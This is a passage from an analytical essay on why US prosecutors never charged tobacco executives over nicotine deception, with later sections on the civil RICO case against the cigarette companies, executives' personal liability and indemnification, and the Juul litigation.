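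*Bronston* would have done little for Campbell, because "I believe nicotine is not addictive" was literally false if he thought nicotine was addictive. The case would have helped James Johnston much more. When Wyden asked what he believed, Johnston answered with a claim about definitions. The claim was arguably true, because some older definitions required intoxication, and the Surgeon General had not found nicotine addictive in 1964 and did so only in 1988, as Ogden recounted at a Department of Justice press conference in 1999. Wyden made the same mistake as Bronston's questioner when he said he would take the answer as a no.

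Meehan tried to avoid the problem of belief by building his perjury case on statements the executives had made without qualification. A blog post, *Lying Murderers* (2011), reproduces this part of his memo, in which he listed three such statements by Campbell and argued that it made no difference if the executives had framed other statements as opinions.

The first statement was "Cigarette smoking is not addictive." A prosecutor could at least call scientists to testify that it is, as evidence that the statement was untrue. But the statute depends on what the witness believed, whether or not he used the word "believe," so the prosecutor would still have to prove what Campbell thought. The second was Campbell's claim that nicotine doesn't make cigarettes a drug or smoking an addiction. It raised the same difficulty, and the FDA and the companies were also disputing whether cigarettes were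 legally a drug.

Campbell's third statement concerned a 1983 paper by Victor DeNoble, a Philip Morris scientist, which the company had stopped him from publishing. Campbell denied that Philip Morris had suppressed a finding that nicotine was addictive. He said the manuscript showed only that rats would give themselves nicotine, and quoted a line in which DeNoble had written that ending prolonged access to it did not produce physiological dependence. Two weeks later DeNoble told the same subcommittee that his team had concluded from its research that nicotine was addictive on a level comparable to cocaine. That badly undercuts Campbell, but Campbell had been describing the manuscript, and his description was at least partly accurate. Even Meehan's memo called Campbell's testimony "highly misleading" and said only that it "may rise to the level of perjury", and under *Bronston* misleading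 testimony alone is not perjury.

The memo's evidence about Campbell's beliefs was also thin. Meehan cited a 1972 report in which William Dunn, the Philip Morris psychologist, described the cigarette as a dispenser for a dose of nicotine. He also cited a 1978 report in which the company's research center observed that acceptable low-nicotine cigarettes might make it easier for smokers to quit and questioned whether introducing them was wise. These reports are excellent evidence of what Philip Morris scientists thought. The 1978 report was written for top executives, but Meehan did not show that Campbell had read it or, if he had, what he thought of it. A jury might have inferred that nobody could run Philip Morris in 1994 and sincerely doubt that nicotine was addictive, much as Judge Kessler later reasoned about the industry's leaders. Prosecutors evidently didn't want to rely on a jury drawing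 that inference beyond a reasonable doubt.

Sandefur was the exception, because Wigand's account of hearing him call nicotine addictive was direct evidence of what he believed. But Wigand was one witness, in open conflict with the company that had fired him. Prosecutors would have needed a document or someone else who had heard similar remarks. Sandefur's death in July 1996 ended the strongest perjury case.

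Bergman and Zill reported that by May 1998 the department had given up on perjury charges because it was difficult to prosecute anyone for a "belief". That difficulty was real, but if a second executive had come forward to say that Campbell used to joke about his customers' addiction, the words "I believe" would not have protected him.

### False statements without an oath

Meehan had also proposed charging the same testimony under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, which prohibits lying to the government. The section also covers concealing a material fact by a trick or scheme, so prosecutors can sometimes use it against half-truths that perjury law doesn't cover. The rule about corroborating witnesses doesn't apply to it. In December 1994, Meehan could cite court decisions holding that the section covered lies to Congress.

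Five months later he no longer could, because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Hubbard v. United States* in May 1995. The section then applied to matters "within the jurisdiction of any department or agency of the United States", and the Court held that a federal court is not a department or agency. The case concerned false papers in a bankruptcy, but in deciding it the justices overruled *United States v. Bramblett*, the 1955 decision that had extended the section to Congress. In 1997 the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed, in a case against a former congresswoman, that the old section no longer covered statements to the House.

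Congress restored the coverage in October 1996. The amended section applies to all three branches, and for Congress it includes statements made in a committee's investigation or review. But the Constitution forbids punishing people under a criminal law passed after they acted, so perjury remained the only straightforward charge for what the seven executives said in April 1994.

Statements to the FDA were different because the FDA is plainly an executive agency. Prosecutors turned to these statements as the case grew. *U.S. Widens Tobacco Industry Inquiry*, published in the Los Angeles Times in September 1996, reported that a perjury probe of several executives had become a broad investigation of false statements to Congress and government agencies, and that about a dozen company employees had received subpoenas from a Washington grand jury.

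### One file closed, and a task force

Late in 1996 the department declined to prosecute Healthy Buildings International, a firm that inspected offices for indoor pollution. The decision did not cover the cigarette companies. The tobacco industry had paid the firm millions of dollars, and the firm's executives had testified around the country that the dangers of secondhand smoke were overrated. Meehan had named the firm and its president as targets. In a one-sentence letter dated November 26, Mary Spearing, the chief of the department's fraud section, told the firm that she had "closed the file" on it. She cited only the evidence then available and the standard of proof in criminal cases.

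The rest of the investigation continued before three grand juries, in Washington, Brooklyn and Manhattan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declines to File Charges in Tobacco Probe*. Cliff Douglas, an anti-tobacco lawyer advising Meehan, said the investigation had reached "a point of no return".

In March 1997 senior FBI officials offered a full-time squad of experienced agents, and a routine assignment for prosecutors who were between cases became one of the Justice Department's major criminal investigations. Bergman and Zill's *Inside the Criminal Probe* (Frontline, 1998), dated May 1998, reports that the task force had more than a dozen lawyers and about as many agents. The civil team that sued the companies in 1999 had 16 lawyers, according to the Department of Justice, so the criminal investigation was not obviously understaffed by May 1998.

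### The case against Brown & Williamson

The task force made the most progress on Y-1, the high-nicotine tobacco that Brown & Williamson had developed in secret. In 1994 ten FDA investigators visited the company. Wigand had already told them about the project, but they didn't reveal that they knew. One of them asked whether the company genetically engineered its plants to change their nicotine. Jack Mitchell, who was on the visit, told Bergman and Zill that the company's people first said no, then corrected themselves and said it had paid for some university research. Later, representatives of Brown & Williamson and of its contractor, DNA Plant Technology, met FDA officials in Washington, and there were tape recordings of meetings.

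This was much better material for a prosecutor than the congressional hearing. Whether someone did a particular thing is a question of fact that a prosecutor can answer without settling the definition of addiction, and tape recordings show who said what.

In January 1998 prosecutors filed their first charge, against DNA Plant Technology, a biotechnology company in Oakland. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Files First Criminal Action in Tobacco Fraud Investigation* (1998) alleges that a US tobacco company hired the firm in 1983 to improve tobacco lines, including Y-1, which contained about 6 percent nicotine. Between 1984 and 1991, employees of both companies allegedly sent seeds to Brazil and elsewhere without the required permits, by courier or hidden on themselves when they traveled. According to prosecutors, the companies grew Y-1 abroad partly to conceal it and partly because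 US rules prohibited growing it commercially. Prosecutors also alleged that the firm knowingly hid the contract and the exports from the FDA in 1994.

The government did not name the tobacco company, but the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Accuses Company of High-Nicotine Plot* (1998) identified it as Brown & Williamson. On January 23 DNA Plant Technology pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor, conspiring to break the seed export law, and promised to cooperate, according to the Department of Justice's *Plant Company Pleads Guilty in Tobacco Fraud Investigation* (1998). A judge later fined it $100,000, as the Media Awareness Project's *Company Fined Over Export Of High-Nicotine Tobacco Seeds* reports. The guilty plea was the investigation's only conviction. The defendant was a supplier, no individual was charged, and Congress had repealed the seed law in 1991.

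The plea was valuable to prosecutors because DNA Plant Technology agreed to cooperate. The exports had ended at least six years earlier, so the five-year statute of limitations would probably have protected Brown & Williamson from the same charge. DNA Plant Technology could waive the limit as part of its deal, but Brown & Williamson had no reason to. Prosecutors could still charge concealment from the FDA in 1994, and they now had a company willing to testify about it. They had also reportedly given immunity to a New Jersey scientist who had worked on the plant, according to the 1997 Los Angeles Times editorial *If They Lied, Prosecute*.

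In the spring of 1998 the task force sent target letters to lawyers for Brown & Williamson and several of its senior executives. In a target letter, prosecutors tell the recipient that they expect to seek an indictment, offer a chance to respond first, and often invite cooperation. Bergman and Zill did not name the executives, but they reported that those notified were said to have attended the recorded FDA meetings and helped prepare the company's written comments on the agency's plan to regulate tobacco. Their sources expected indictments within months. No US tobacco executive is publicly known to have come closer to a federal charge over deception about nicotine.

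Prosecutors never brought the charges, and the most likely legal reason is the FDA's uncertain authority. Under section 1001, a false statement is a crime only in a matter within an agency's jurisdiction. *Justice Reverses* (Cloud, Fairclough and Davis, 1999), a *Wall Street Journal* article that survives in a news service's summary, reported that several prosecutors worried about bringing charges for lies to an agency that had no authority over the industry at the time. In August 1998, a few months after the target letters, a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA could not regulate tobacco, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2000.

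The worry was reasonable but not conclusive. Courts have read "jurisdiction" in this law broadly, and an agency investigating whether it may regulate a product arguably has jurisdiction to ask about it. Mitchell maintained that a company has to give the government honest answers even if it isn't in a regulated industry. A trial judge might well have accepted this argument, but the prosecutors would have been risking a very expensive case on it, against a company that had just beaten the FDA on a closely related question.

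### Conspiracy, tax fraud and racketeering

The task force also considered charging a conspiracy to defraud the United States. That crime covers agreements to obstruct a government agency's work by deceit. It doesn't require that any single statement be false, so a campaign of carefully worded half-truths could qualify. A conspiracy case would also have let prosecutors charge lawyers alongside executives. They were studying a Florida drug case in which a judge had let a jury decide whether lawyers for the Cali cartel were advisers or conspirators, although that jury had deadlocked. The time limit for charging a conspiracy runs from the last act that furthered it, so prosecutors can use earlier conduct as evidence.

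Nobody has published an explanation of why this theory failed. If the agency the companies deceived was the FDA, the doubts about its authority would have weakened a conspiracy charge as well. Prosecutors would also have had to prove that particular people agreed to the deception, which usually requires an insider's help.

The tax theory from Brooklyn was also still under consideration in 1998, but it had a weakness that Bergman and Zill don't discuss. Businesses can generally deduct what they spend on public relations and legal defense. Even if the council's research was a sham, much of the $500 million might have been deductible as one of those expenses, and prosecutors would then have had trouble showing that the Treasury had lost much. A tax credit is worth more than a deduction, and Meehan had found a 1983 letter in which R.J. Reynolds's general counsel expected to claim a new credit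 for research grants. But Meehan admitted that he didn't know what the companies had actually done. The False Claims Act, which he suggested using, is a civil law that excludes tax claims.

Early on, FBI agents and some others in the department wanted to use criminal RICO, the most ambitious option. It carries heavier sentences and would have let prosecutors present the industry's conduct since the 1950s as one enterprise if at least one of the crimes was recent. G. Robert Blakey, the law professor who had drafted the statute, thought it would relax the deadline the task force faced.

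The department rejected it. Bergman and Zill reported that this was partly because the Fraud Section, which ran the case, rarely used RICO, while the sections that prosecuted drugs and organized crime used it routinely. That seems a poor reason to narrow a case of this size. But Blakey's approach would have solved only the problem of time. The underlying crimes would have been mail and wire fraud, so prosecutors would still have had to prove each executive's specific intent. A prosecutor who could not prove what Campbell believed for a perjury charge would have had much the same difficulty proving fraud.

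Fraud on consumers may have been a better charge than perjury, the charge that the hearing had made famous. Meehan's memo cited appeals court decisions that had upheld mail fraud convictions of people who were recklessly indifferent to whether their statements were true. Under those decisions, an executive who had deliberately avoided learning whether cigarettes were addictive could be guilty of defrauding smokers even if he had not committed perjury. Each new mailing is also a separate offense, so advertisements from the mid-1990s were well within the time limit. Bergman and Zill's list of what the task force was pursuing in 1998 includes conspiracy to defraud, but the rest of the list mostly concerns deceiving the government and the courts.

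### The closing of the investigation

By 1998 the companies' leaders had changed what they said. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids noted that January that none of the seven men who testified in 1994 was still a chief executive. A day later, according to a PBS timeline, their successors told Congress that nicotine was addictive under current definitions of the word and that smoking may cause cancer. Anti-smoking campaigners took this as proof that the earlier testimony had been false. But the phrase "current definitions" would have helped the defense in a perjury trial, because it implied that the definition had changed rather than what the companies knew.

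The five-year limit for bringing charges over the 1994 hearing expired in April 1999. The department began scaling back the investigation that spring, and several more deadlines for charges passed over the summer, according to the Associated Press' *Justice sues tobacco companies to recover billions* (1999). On September 22, 1999, the day the department filed its civil RICO suit, Reno announced that it was closing the investigation without charges. The department mentioned the closure in one sentence of its press release and gave no reasons for it.

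### Why nobody was indicted

The department has never explained its decision, and grand jury secrecy prevents prosecutors from disclosing most of what they collected. The public record establishes the dates, the DNA Plant Technology plea and the closure. Almost everything about motives comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, some in 1998, when they still expected indictments. The explanations below are therefore inferences, though some have much more support than others.

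Weak law is the best-supported explanation. The published decisions show that *Hubbard* removed the easier charge for lying to Congress. The doubt about FDA jurisdiction was also real, and Cloud and colleagues reported that it bothered the prosecutors at the time. But weak law explains why prosecutors lost particular charges better than it explains why they found no charge to bring against any executive.

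The shortage of inside witnesses seems at least as important as the legal problems, because better witnesses would have solved several of them. One veteran investigator told Bergman and Zill that "we get more informants from the Mafia" than from inside tobacco. The FBI set up a website to invite tips, but there is no sign that it had much success. Prosecutors gave immunity to Philip Morris scientists, who then told the grand jury little, according to Cloud and colleagues. Apart from Wigand, the task force had to depend heavily on documents, which are good evidence of what a company knew but often poor evidence of what its president thought. Prosecutors get members of organized crime groups to testify by threatening them with long prison sentences. Tobacco executives and scientists had little reason to fear such a sentence, so few had much to gain by talking.

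The five-year time limit only partly explains why prosecutors closed the case. It ended any case about the April 1994 hearing. But the target letters also concerned Brown & Williamson's comments on a rule that the FDA did not propose until August 1995. Prosecutors could have charged a lie in those comments until at least August 2000, nearly a year after they closed the case. The limit mattered more because the department had let almost three of the five years pass before the FBI squad arrived.

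Money helped the defense, though it is hard to say how much. According to Cloud and colleagues, Brown & Williamson persuaded a judge to deny the government certain company documents. A source of Bergman and Zill's thought that extensive lawyering, especially by Philip Morris, made the case very difficult. In a case built on documents, a company that can afford to contest every request can outlast a five-year deadline. This had in effect already happened in Brooklyn, where prosecutors requested too many documents and then had to spend time reading them.

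The department's own choices are another possible explanation. It started slowly, put perjury first although that was probably the hardest charge to prove, and turned down RICO partly out of habit. It was also cautious about suing the industry in civil court. Blakey recalled "the most incredibly hostile reception" when he urged the department to sue in January 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Suit Represents a Quick Reversal*. But his audience was mostly Civil Division lawyers assessing a different case, so this is only indirect evidence about the criminal prosecutors. No published evidence supports the more suspicious theory that the department gave up the criminal case in exchange for some larger settlement. The companies' lawyers did try to get clauses limiting their clients' exposure into the tobacco bill that Congress debated in 1998, but the bill failed.

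Prosecutors probably had a respectable case against a few people at Brown & Williamson for misleading the FDA, and a poor one against the seven chief executives for what they told Congress. A bolder department might have brought the first case, though it might have lost on jurisdiction. Even a conviction would have punished people only for hiding a tobacco plant from regulators, not for decades of false statements to smokers about disease.

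Under federal rules, the lawyers who sued the companies that September could see the material the grand juries had gathered only with a judge's permission. Ogden said they had written their complaint without any documents originally obtained through the criminal investigation. They relied heavily on documents that the states had already forced into public view.

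## Civil suits and why companies were the defendants

The government lawyers who sued the cigarette companies in September 1999 had an easier task than the prosecutors. They only had to prove that the fraud was more likely than not, and they didn't face the five-year limit on criminal charges. The Department of Justice's *United States' Final Proposed Conclusions of Law* (2004) quotes a Senate report on RICO, which says that no general time limit applies when the government brings a civil suit to enforce public policy. The lawyers could therefore have sued executives over conduct from decades earlier, but they sued nine companies and two trade bodies instead.

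### United States v. Philip Morris

The government mainly wanted money, far more than any individual had. Reno (1999) said in *Statement by Attorney General Janet Reno on the Filing* that she wanted to recover what the government had spent treating smokers, make the companies give up what they had earned unlawfully and disclose their research, and warn young people about smoking. She put federal spending on diseases caused by cigarettes at more than $20 billion a year.

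Two of the three statutes in the complaint allow the government to recover medical costs. Under the Medical Care Recovery Act, it can reclaim the cost of treating someone whom another party wrongfully injured. Under the Medicare Secondary Payer Act, it can reclaim Medicare payments from insurers and self-insured businesses that should have paid first. Judge Kessler dismissed both claims in September 2000. She concluded that Congress had not meant the first law to cover Medicare's costs, and that the second did not let the government treat any alleged wrongdoer as an insurer.

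That left RICO. In a civil RICO case, the government can't collect damages and can ask only for equitable relief, which mostly means court orders to do something or stop doing it. The government argued that this could include disgorgement, the surrender of profits made by fraud, and asked for $280 billion.

The companies appealed on this point, and in February 2005, with the trial under way, the appeals court ruled for them two to one, with Judge Tatel dissenting. RICO lets judges "prevent and restrain" violations. Sentelle wrote for the majority in *United States of America, Appellee* that these words cover only orders aimed at future conduct, while disgorgement is measured by past conduct. The government argued that a company that expects to lose its profits has less reason to commit fraud. That is true of almost any painful penalty, and the majority didn't think Congress had authorized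 all of them.

The trial lasted nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 Kessler issued a 1,683-page opinion. She found that the companies had lied about disease, addiction, secondhand smoke, their control of nicotine levels and their marketing to young people. She also found that they had falsely presented light cigarettes as less dangerous and had suppressed research and documents. But she held that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes.

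The remedies were mild by comparison. Kessler prohibited terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to open their litigation documents to the public and publish corrective statements. The original order required the statements to run on a major television network every week for a year and in 35 newspapers, according to CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*. The companies had to pay the government's legal costs, but nothing to smokers. Kessler refused to make them fund a national program to help people quit. *Making Sense of the DOJ Ruling*, a commentary written for the tobacco control movement, called the decision "seemingly incongruous" and said the 2005 appeal ruling had constrained her.

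In 2009 the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the judgment but ordered the dismissal of the two trade bodies and set aside four parts of the remedy. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010. The parties then fought over the corrective statements for seven more years. Kessler had wanted the statements to include a court's finding that the companies "deliberately deceived the American public". In 2015 the appeals court struck out that wording because it concerned past conduct. The statements that appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017 described the dangers of smoking and disclosed that a federal court had ordered the companies to publish them. They did not mention fraud or identify anyone who had committed it.

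### How judges found a company's intent without trying an executive

The government had to prove specific intent to defraud, and a company can have that intent only through its people. So although no executive was on trial, the judges had to decide what executives had been thinking. In its post-trial brief, the Department of Justice (2005) argued that they could either combine what a company's employees knew and intended, or find, company by company, that particular employees and agents had intended to defraud.

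The appeals court relied on the second approach. It described a pattern in which a company's research points to a conclusion, such as that smoking is addictive, internal memos acknowledge that conclusion, and the chief executive or another senior official then publicly says the opposite. A judge may infer from this that the speaker meant to defraud, even though the memos "may or may not have gone directly to the executive". The law then attributes the speaker's intent to the company.

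It is hard to show that the executive who made a statement knew what the memos said, and the judges inferred this from the executive's rank. The research was also central to the business, since the companies used it to plan products and advertising, so it would be odd for the president of a cigarette company not to know what his scientists thought about nicotine.

The evidence on addiction fits the pattern well. William Farone testified that executives, scientists and marketing people at Philip Morris widely accepted that nicotine was the main reason people became addicted to smoking. But the company's president said in a deposition quoted in *Time* magazine that cigarettes were not addictive unless an attachment to Gummi Bears was an addiction too. The evidence on light cigarettes is similar. A 1978 memo at British American Tobacco recorded that most habitual smokers who switched to a weaker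 brand would take in more smoke to get the same nicotine. The companies kept promoting these brands to smokers worried about their health.

The appeals court added that the knowledge was so widespread that the executives had at least been reckless about whether their statements were true, and that recklessness was enough. This made the government's task easier, because an executive who avoided the research would be no better off than one who read it and lied.

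All this is convincing as a case against the companies, but less convincing as a case against any given executive. Suppose five executives approve a false advertisement, and the evidence gives each a 37 percent chance of having known it was false. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them knew is about 90 percent, even though each one probably didn't know. Executives talk to each other, so the chances would not be independent, and the appeals court did require wrongful intent by specific employees. But many of the findings describe executives as a group, and a judge can be much surer that someone in the group knew than that any particular member did.

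### What naming executives would have added

RICO would have allowed the government to sue individuals, because the statute applies to any "person", human or corporate, who conducts an enterprise's affairs through a pattern of crimes. Kessler defined the tobacco enterprise to include the companies' agents and employees, so the executives were part of it even though they were not defendants.

The most useful thing the government could have won against executives was a ban on working in the tobacco industry. RICO lets a judge restrict any person's future activities, including by barring him from the same line of business. In 2004 the Department of Justice quoted a Senate report that described this purpose, saying that people who run an organization by racketeering "can be legally separated from the organization". The government had already used civil RICO this way against corrupt leaders of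 the Teamsters, a large labor union.

At the tobacco trial, Max Bazerman, a Harvard business professor who testified for the government, proposed that court-appointed monitors consider removing senior managers. He later said that Justice Department lawyers had pressed him to weaken that testimony. Judge Kessler refused to appoint a monitor to investigate and restructure the companies.

However, a ban would have been hard to get against the people most responsible for the deception. Under RICO, the government had to show a reasonable likelihood of future violations. Kessler issued no injunction against Liggett or the two trade bodies because she thought they were unlikely to offend again, and a retired executive could have made the same argument. Joseph Cullman died a few months before the trial began.

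The executives still in office were better targets. Kessler expected more fraud partly because veteran employees with long ties to the companies still led them. That finding would have helped justify an order against those veterans if they had been defendants. But a federal injunction against a company already binds officers who know about it, so naming them as defendants would have added little beyond the power to remove them or ban them from the industry.

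Naming individuals would also have had drawbacks. Each would have wanted his own lawyers, in a case that took five years to reach trial. An individual, unlike a company, can refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate him. A judge in a civil case may hold that silence against a defendant, but the government would probably still have preferred his testimony. The government would also have had to prove each man's part in the fraud, which the companies could have contested one executive at a time.

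Suing only the companies was reasonable in 1999, when the government hoped to collect hundreds of billions of dollars. The decision looks worse in light of the 2005 ruling, which ended the government's claim to that money. A ban on individuals was then one of the few severe remedies left, but no individuals were defendants in the case.

A public judgment against a named person would also have had some value. R.J. Reynolds could complain to the Supreme Court that nobody had alleged fraud by any individual, partly because of whom the government had chosen to sue. The companies paid even when Kessler knew exactly which people had broken a rule. *Judge Fines Philip Morris $2.75 Million for E-Mail Destruction* (Corr, 2004) reports that she fined Philip Morris and its parent over the lost e-mails of the eleven senior employees.

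### What a smoker had to prove

For an injured smoker seeking compensation, an executive is usually a worse defendant than the company. Under the personal participation rule, the smoker must connect the executive to the particular wrong, for example by showing that the executive approved a false advertisement.

Courts state the rule for carelessness a little differently. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the California Supreme Court let a woman sue the directors of her condominium association after it left her unit without adequate outdoor lighting and an intruder attacked her. The directors could be personally liable if they had authorized or taken part in the wrong, or if they knew, or should have known, that something under their control was dangerous to her and carelessly failed to act. The second ground would help a smoker suing an executive, but not every state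 allows it, and the smoker would still have to show that the danger was under that executive's control.

Cullman's 1971 television interview gives a smoker about as strong a case against an executive as she could hope for. He clearly participated, because he made the statements himself, and they contradicted what his research chief had told him. But a woman who had smoked during pregnancy would still have to show that she saw or heard about the interview and relied on it. If she sued instead over his silence about the danger, she would have to show that he personally owed her a duty to speak. Such a duty is much easier to establish for the company, because it made and sold the cigarettes. A claim that the cigarettes were defective can also be brought against the companies that made or sold them, but usually not against their employees.

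Reliance was difficult to prove even against companies. Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman, smoked for about forty years and died of lung cancer in 1984. In 1988 a jury in Judge Sarokin's court awarded her husband $400,000 from Liggett, the first damages against a cigarette company in such a case. But the jurors rejected the fraud and conspiracy claims, and an appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court decided that federal law on cigarette labels did not rule out fraud claims, but the family dropped the case that year.

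Reliance is still a problem for smokers who sue. In *Prentice v. R.J. Reynolds* (2022), the Florida Supreme Court held that a smoker's family had to prove he had relied on some statement that left out the dangers of smoking. Showing that the companies had concealed those dangers was not enough. In the federal government's own case, the D.C. Circuit required only that the companies' false statements concern something important to a reasonable person, without proof that anyone bought cigarettes because of them.

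A smoker who sued a company at least didn't have to show which executive was responsible. An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. A jury that believed Philip Morris had lied could therefore hold it liable without choosing among Cullman, his research chief and his lawyers. Suing Cullman as well would require the smoker to argue more points and gain little, since Philip Morris could pay any damages in full.

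Plaintiffs could also seek far larger damages from companies than from executives, partly because juries consider what a defendant can afford when they set punitive damages. In *Engle*, a suit on behalf of Florida smokers, the jury awarded $145 billion in punitive damages in 2000. The state's supreme court set the award aside in 2006 but let individual smokers use many of the jury's findings in their own suits.

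Geography also made executives harder to sue. A cigarette company sells its products in every state, so smokers can normally sue it in their home state. But the Supreme Court held in *Calder v. Jones* (1984) that courts must judge an employee's contacts with a state separately from the employer's. A Florida smoker who sued a New York executive in Florida might have had to spend months arguing about whether the case belonged there.

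Nobody appears to have counted how often smokers named executives as defendants. In the best-known cases, including *Cipollone* and *Engle*, smokers sued manufacturers and sometimes the industry's trade bodies. When they added other defendants, they often chose local shops or distributors, whose presence could help keep a case in state court. Some complaints may well have named executives, and those claims may have ended early or quietly. No such claim is known to have led to a judgment ordering a US cigarette executive to pay a smoker.

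### Why shareholders did little better

Shareholders had more reason to sue executives, because a company's money already belongs indirectly to its shareholders. They sue over losses on their shares, so they don't have to prove that anyone got sick.

The large tobacco shareholder case of the 1990s was about cigarette prices, not disease. On April 2, 1993, Philip Morris sharply cut the price of Marlboro cigarettes, and its shares fell by more than a fifth in a day. Investors sued the company and its executives for allegedly giving misleading assurances about prices. In *San Leandro Emergency Medical Group Profit Sharing Plan v. Philip Morris* (1996), the federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim about pricing.

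A securities case about health would have faced a different problem, because investors must show that the market was misled, and professional investors had known since 1964 that the Surgeon General blamed cigarettes for lung cancer. Cigarette packs also carried a warning, so an executive's denial was unlikely to fool a fund manager. The companies' secret files were a better basis for a claim, because they affected how much the companies might lose in court. But investors would have had to prove that an executive knowingly or recklessly concealed that risk and that the concealment caused their losses.

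In a derivative suit, shareholders sue on the company's behalf. Profit is not a complete defense, at least in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. In a 2011 case about the mining company Massey Energy, a Delaware judge explained that directors breach their duty of loyalty if they knowingly make a company break the law, even if they think doing so will be profitable. But shareholders first have to ask the board to sue, or show that the directors couldn't fairly decide whether to. They then have to prove that the leaders knew the company was breaking the law and that the company suffered a loss. No such suit is known to have made a tobacco executive pay for deceiving smokers.

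Investors had more success with a lawsuit over e-cigarettes. Altria, Philip Morris's parent, bought a 35 percent stake in the e-cigarette company Juul Labs for $12.8 billion in 2018 and soon lost most of its investment. Altria's shareholders sued it, some of its executives, and Juul's leaders for playing down the risks of Juul's marketing to young people. The case settled for $90 million.

### Who pays when someone sues an officer

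Even if a smoker had won against an executive, the company might well have paid, because state law allows companies to indemnify their officers. Section 145 of Delaware's corporation law set the rules for Brown & Williamson and later Juul, both Delaware companies. Philip Morris is a Virginia company, and Virginia law lets companies indemnify their officers quite broadly, though not against liability for willful misconduct.

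If an outsider such as a smoker sues an officer, a Delaware company may pay the officer's legal costs and any settlement or judgment against him. It may do so only if he acted in good faith and reasonably believed that he was serving the company's interests, or at least not opposing them. An executive who lied to protect cigarette sales might say that he was serving the company's interests, but knowingly defrauding customers is very hard to describe as good faith.

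Somebody has to decide, however, whether he acted in good faith. For a current officer, that decision belongs to directors who aren't involved in the case, an independent lawyer or the shareholders. Settling doesn't create a presumption against him. The company can also pay his lawyers during the case if he promises to return the money should he turn out not to be entitled to it. If he wins, the company generally must cover his legal costs.

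Delaware is stricter when the suit is derivative. The company may pay the officer's legal costs but not a settlement or judgment, because the officer would pay that money back to the company.

Insurance fills much of that gap. Section 145 lets a company buy insurance for its officers even against liabilities it couldn't legally pay itself. Directors' and officers' insurance typically reimburses a company for what it pays on its officers' behalf, and pays the officers directly when the company can't. Most policies exclude deliberate fraud, but usually only after a final judgment has established it. In *RSUI Indemnity v. Murdock* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the state's public policy doesn't prohibit insurance against fraud.

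Many of these policies also exclude claims for bodily injury. If a tobacco company hid cancer research, an insurer that would cover investors' losses might still refuse to cover claims from people who developed cancer.

Suppose a widow sues the president of a Delaware cigarette company for fraud and demands $10 million. His lawyers cost another $2 million. The company has ample money, and its insurance reimburses what it pays for him beyond the first $1 million. The table shows who ends up paying, in millions of dollars, with a shareholders' suit of the same size in the last row for comparison.

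| How the case ends | Company | Insurer | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| The widow settles for the full $10 million, and the policy covers injury claims | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| She settles for the same amount, but the policy excludes bodily injury | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| A court finally rules that he committed deliberate fraud | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Shareholders bring a derivative suit instead and settle for $10 million | 1 | 11 | 0 |

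The first two rows apply if the company decides he acted in good faith. In the third, he owes the widow $10 million and has to repay the $2 million that the company advanced for his lawyers. If he can't repay the advance, the company bears that cost. In the last row, the insurer pays the $10 million settlement directly to the company.

The president pays only in the third row, so he has a strong reason to settle before a verdict. The widow does too, because if she proves that he deliberately lied, she may lose access to the company's indemnity and the insurance and have to collect from his house and savings. Perversely, a plaintiff who proves the worst conduct by an executive may collect less from him than one who settles. The widow can avoid this by suing the company as well, because it is liable for his fraud in its own right. The company can then settle the claims against both itself and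 the president without anyone having to decide whether he acted in good faith.

These protections depend on the company being able to pay. If it goes bankrupt and its insurance excludes bodily injury, its president may have to pay a settlement himself. The president of Philip Morris was unlikely to face this, but it was a real danger for the people who ran Juul.

### Juul's founders and directors

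Juul Labs sold e-cigarettes that became very popular with American teenagers. Thousands of users, school districts and local governments sued it, alleging among other things that its products were more addictive than advertised. Unlike most tobacco plaintiffs, many also sued the company's founders, James Monsees and Adam Bowen, and three directors, Nicholas Pritzker, Hoyoung Huh and Riaz Valani.

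The plaintiffs' theory closely followed the personal participation rule. They accused the founders of helping to design the product and mislead people about it. They accused the directors of doing much more than directors normally do, alleging that after Monsees stepped down as chief executive in 2015, Pritzker, Huh and Valani ran the company through an executive committee and pushed its marketing to young people.

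The five men asked Judge William Orrick in San Francisco to dismiss the claims. Monsees and Bowen argued that they had not personally taken part in testing, designing, marketing or selling the e-cigarettes. According to Courthouse News, Orrick found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that both founders committed acts with "the intent and impact of misleading the public". He also let most of the fraud and negligence claims against the directors go forward, seeing little merit in their argument that they had no direct role.

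This decision was about the pleadings, so Orrick assumed that the allegations were true and did not find that anyone had lied. The result also varied with state law. Silva (2022) reported that Orrick twice dismissed claims against the three directors in cases from Louisiana and Mississippi because the plaintiffs hadn't identified law in those states that supported the claims.

Still, the plaintiffs got much further than smokers generally did against tobacco executives. Juul was a young company with a few very active leaders, all of them alive, and the alleged conduct was only a few years old. The participation rule is much easier to satisfy in a company like that than in one where a president approves statements written by lawyers and publicists. But even a founder who runs his company can defeat such claims, as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta later did in some of the social media suits.

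The claims against Juul's leaders never reached a verdict. In December 2022 Juul settled more than 5,000 cases brought by about 10,000 plaintiffs. The settlement covered its officers and directors as well as the company, Convenience Store News reported. Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' lead firms, announced it as four separate settlements. Juul did not disclose the amount. Bloomberg put it at $1.2 billion. *The Wall Street Journal* reported $1.7 billion, a figure repeated in SEATCA's *Vaping Settlement by Juul Is Said to Total $1.7 Billion* (2022).

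Juul was close to bankruptcy and raised the money by selling equity. Pritzker and Valani had been among the investors discussing a bailout, according to FOX 29's *Juul settles over 5,000 vaping lawsuits, settlement not disclosed* (2022). Lenders who later sued Juul said a group of insiders led by the two men had committed $1.225 billion to resolve the cases.

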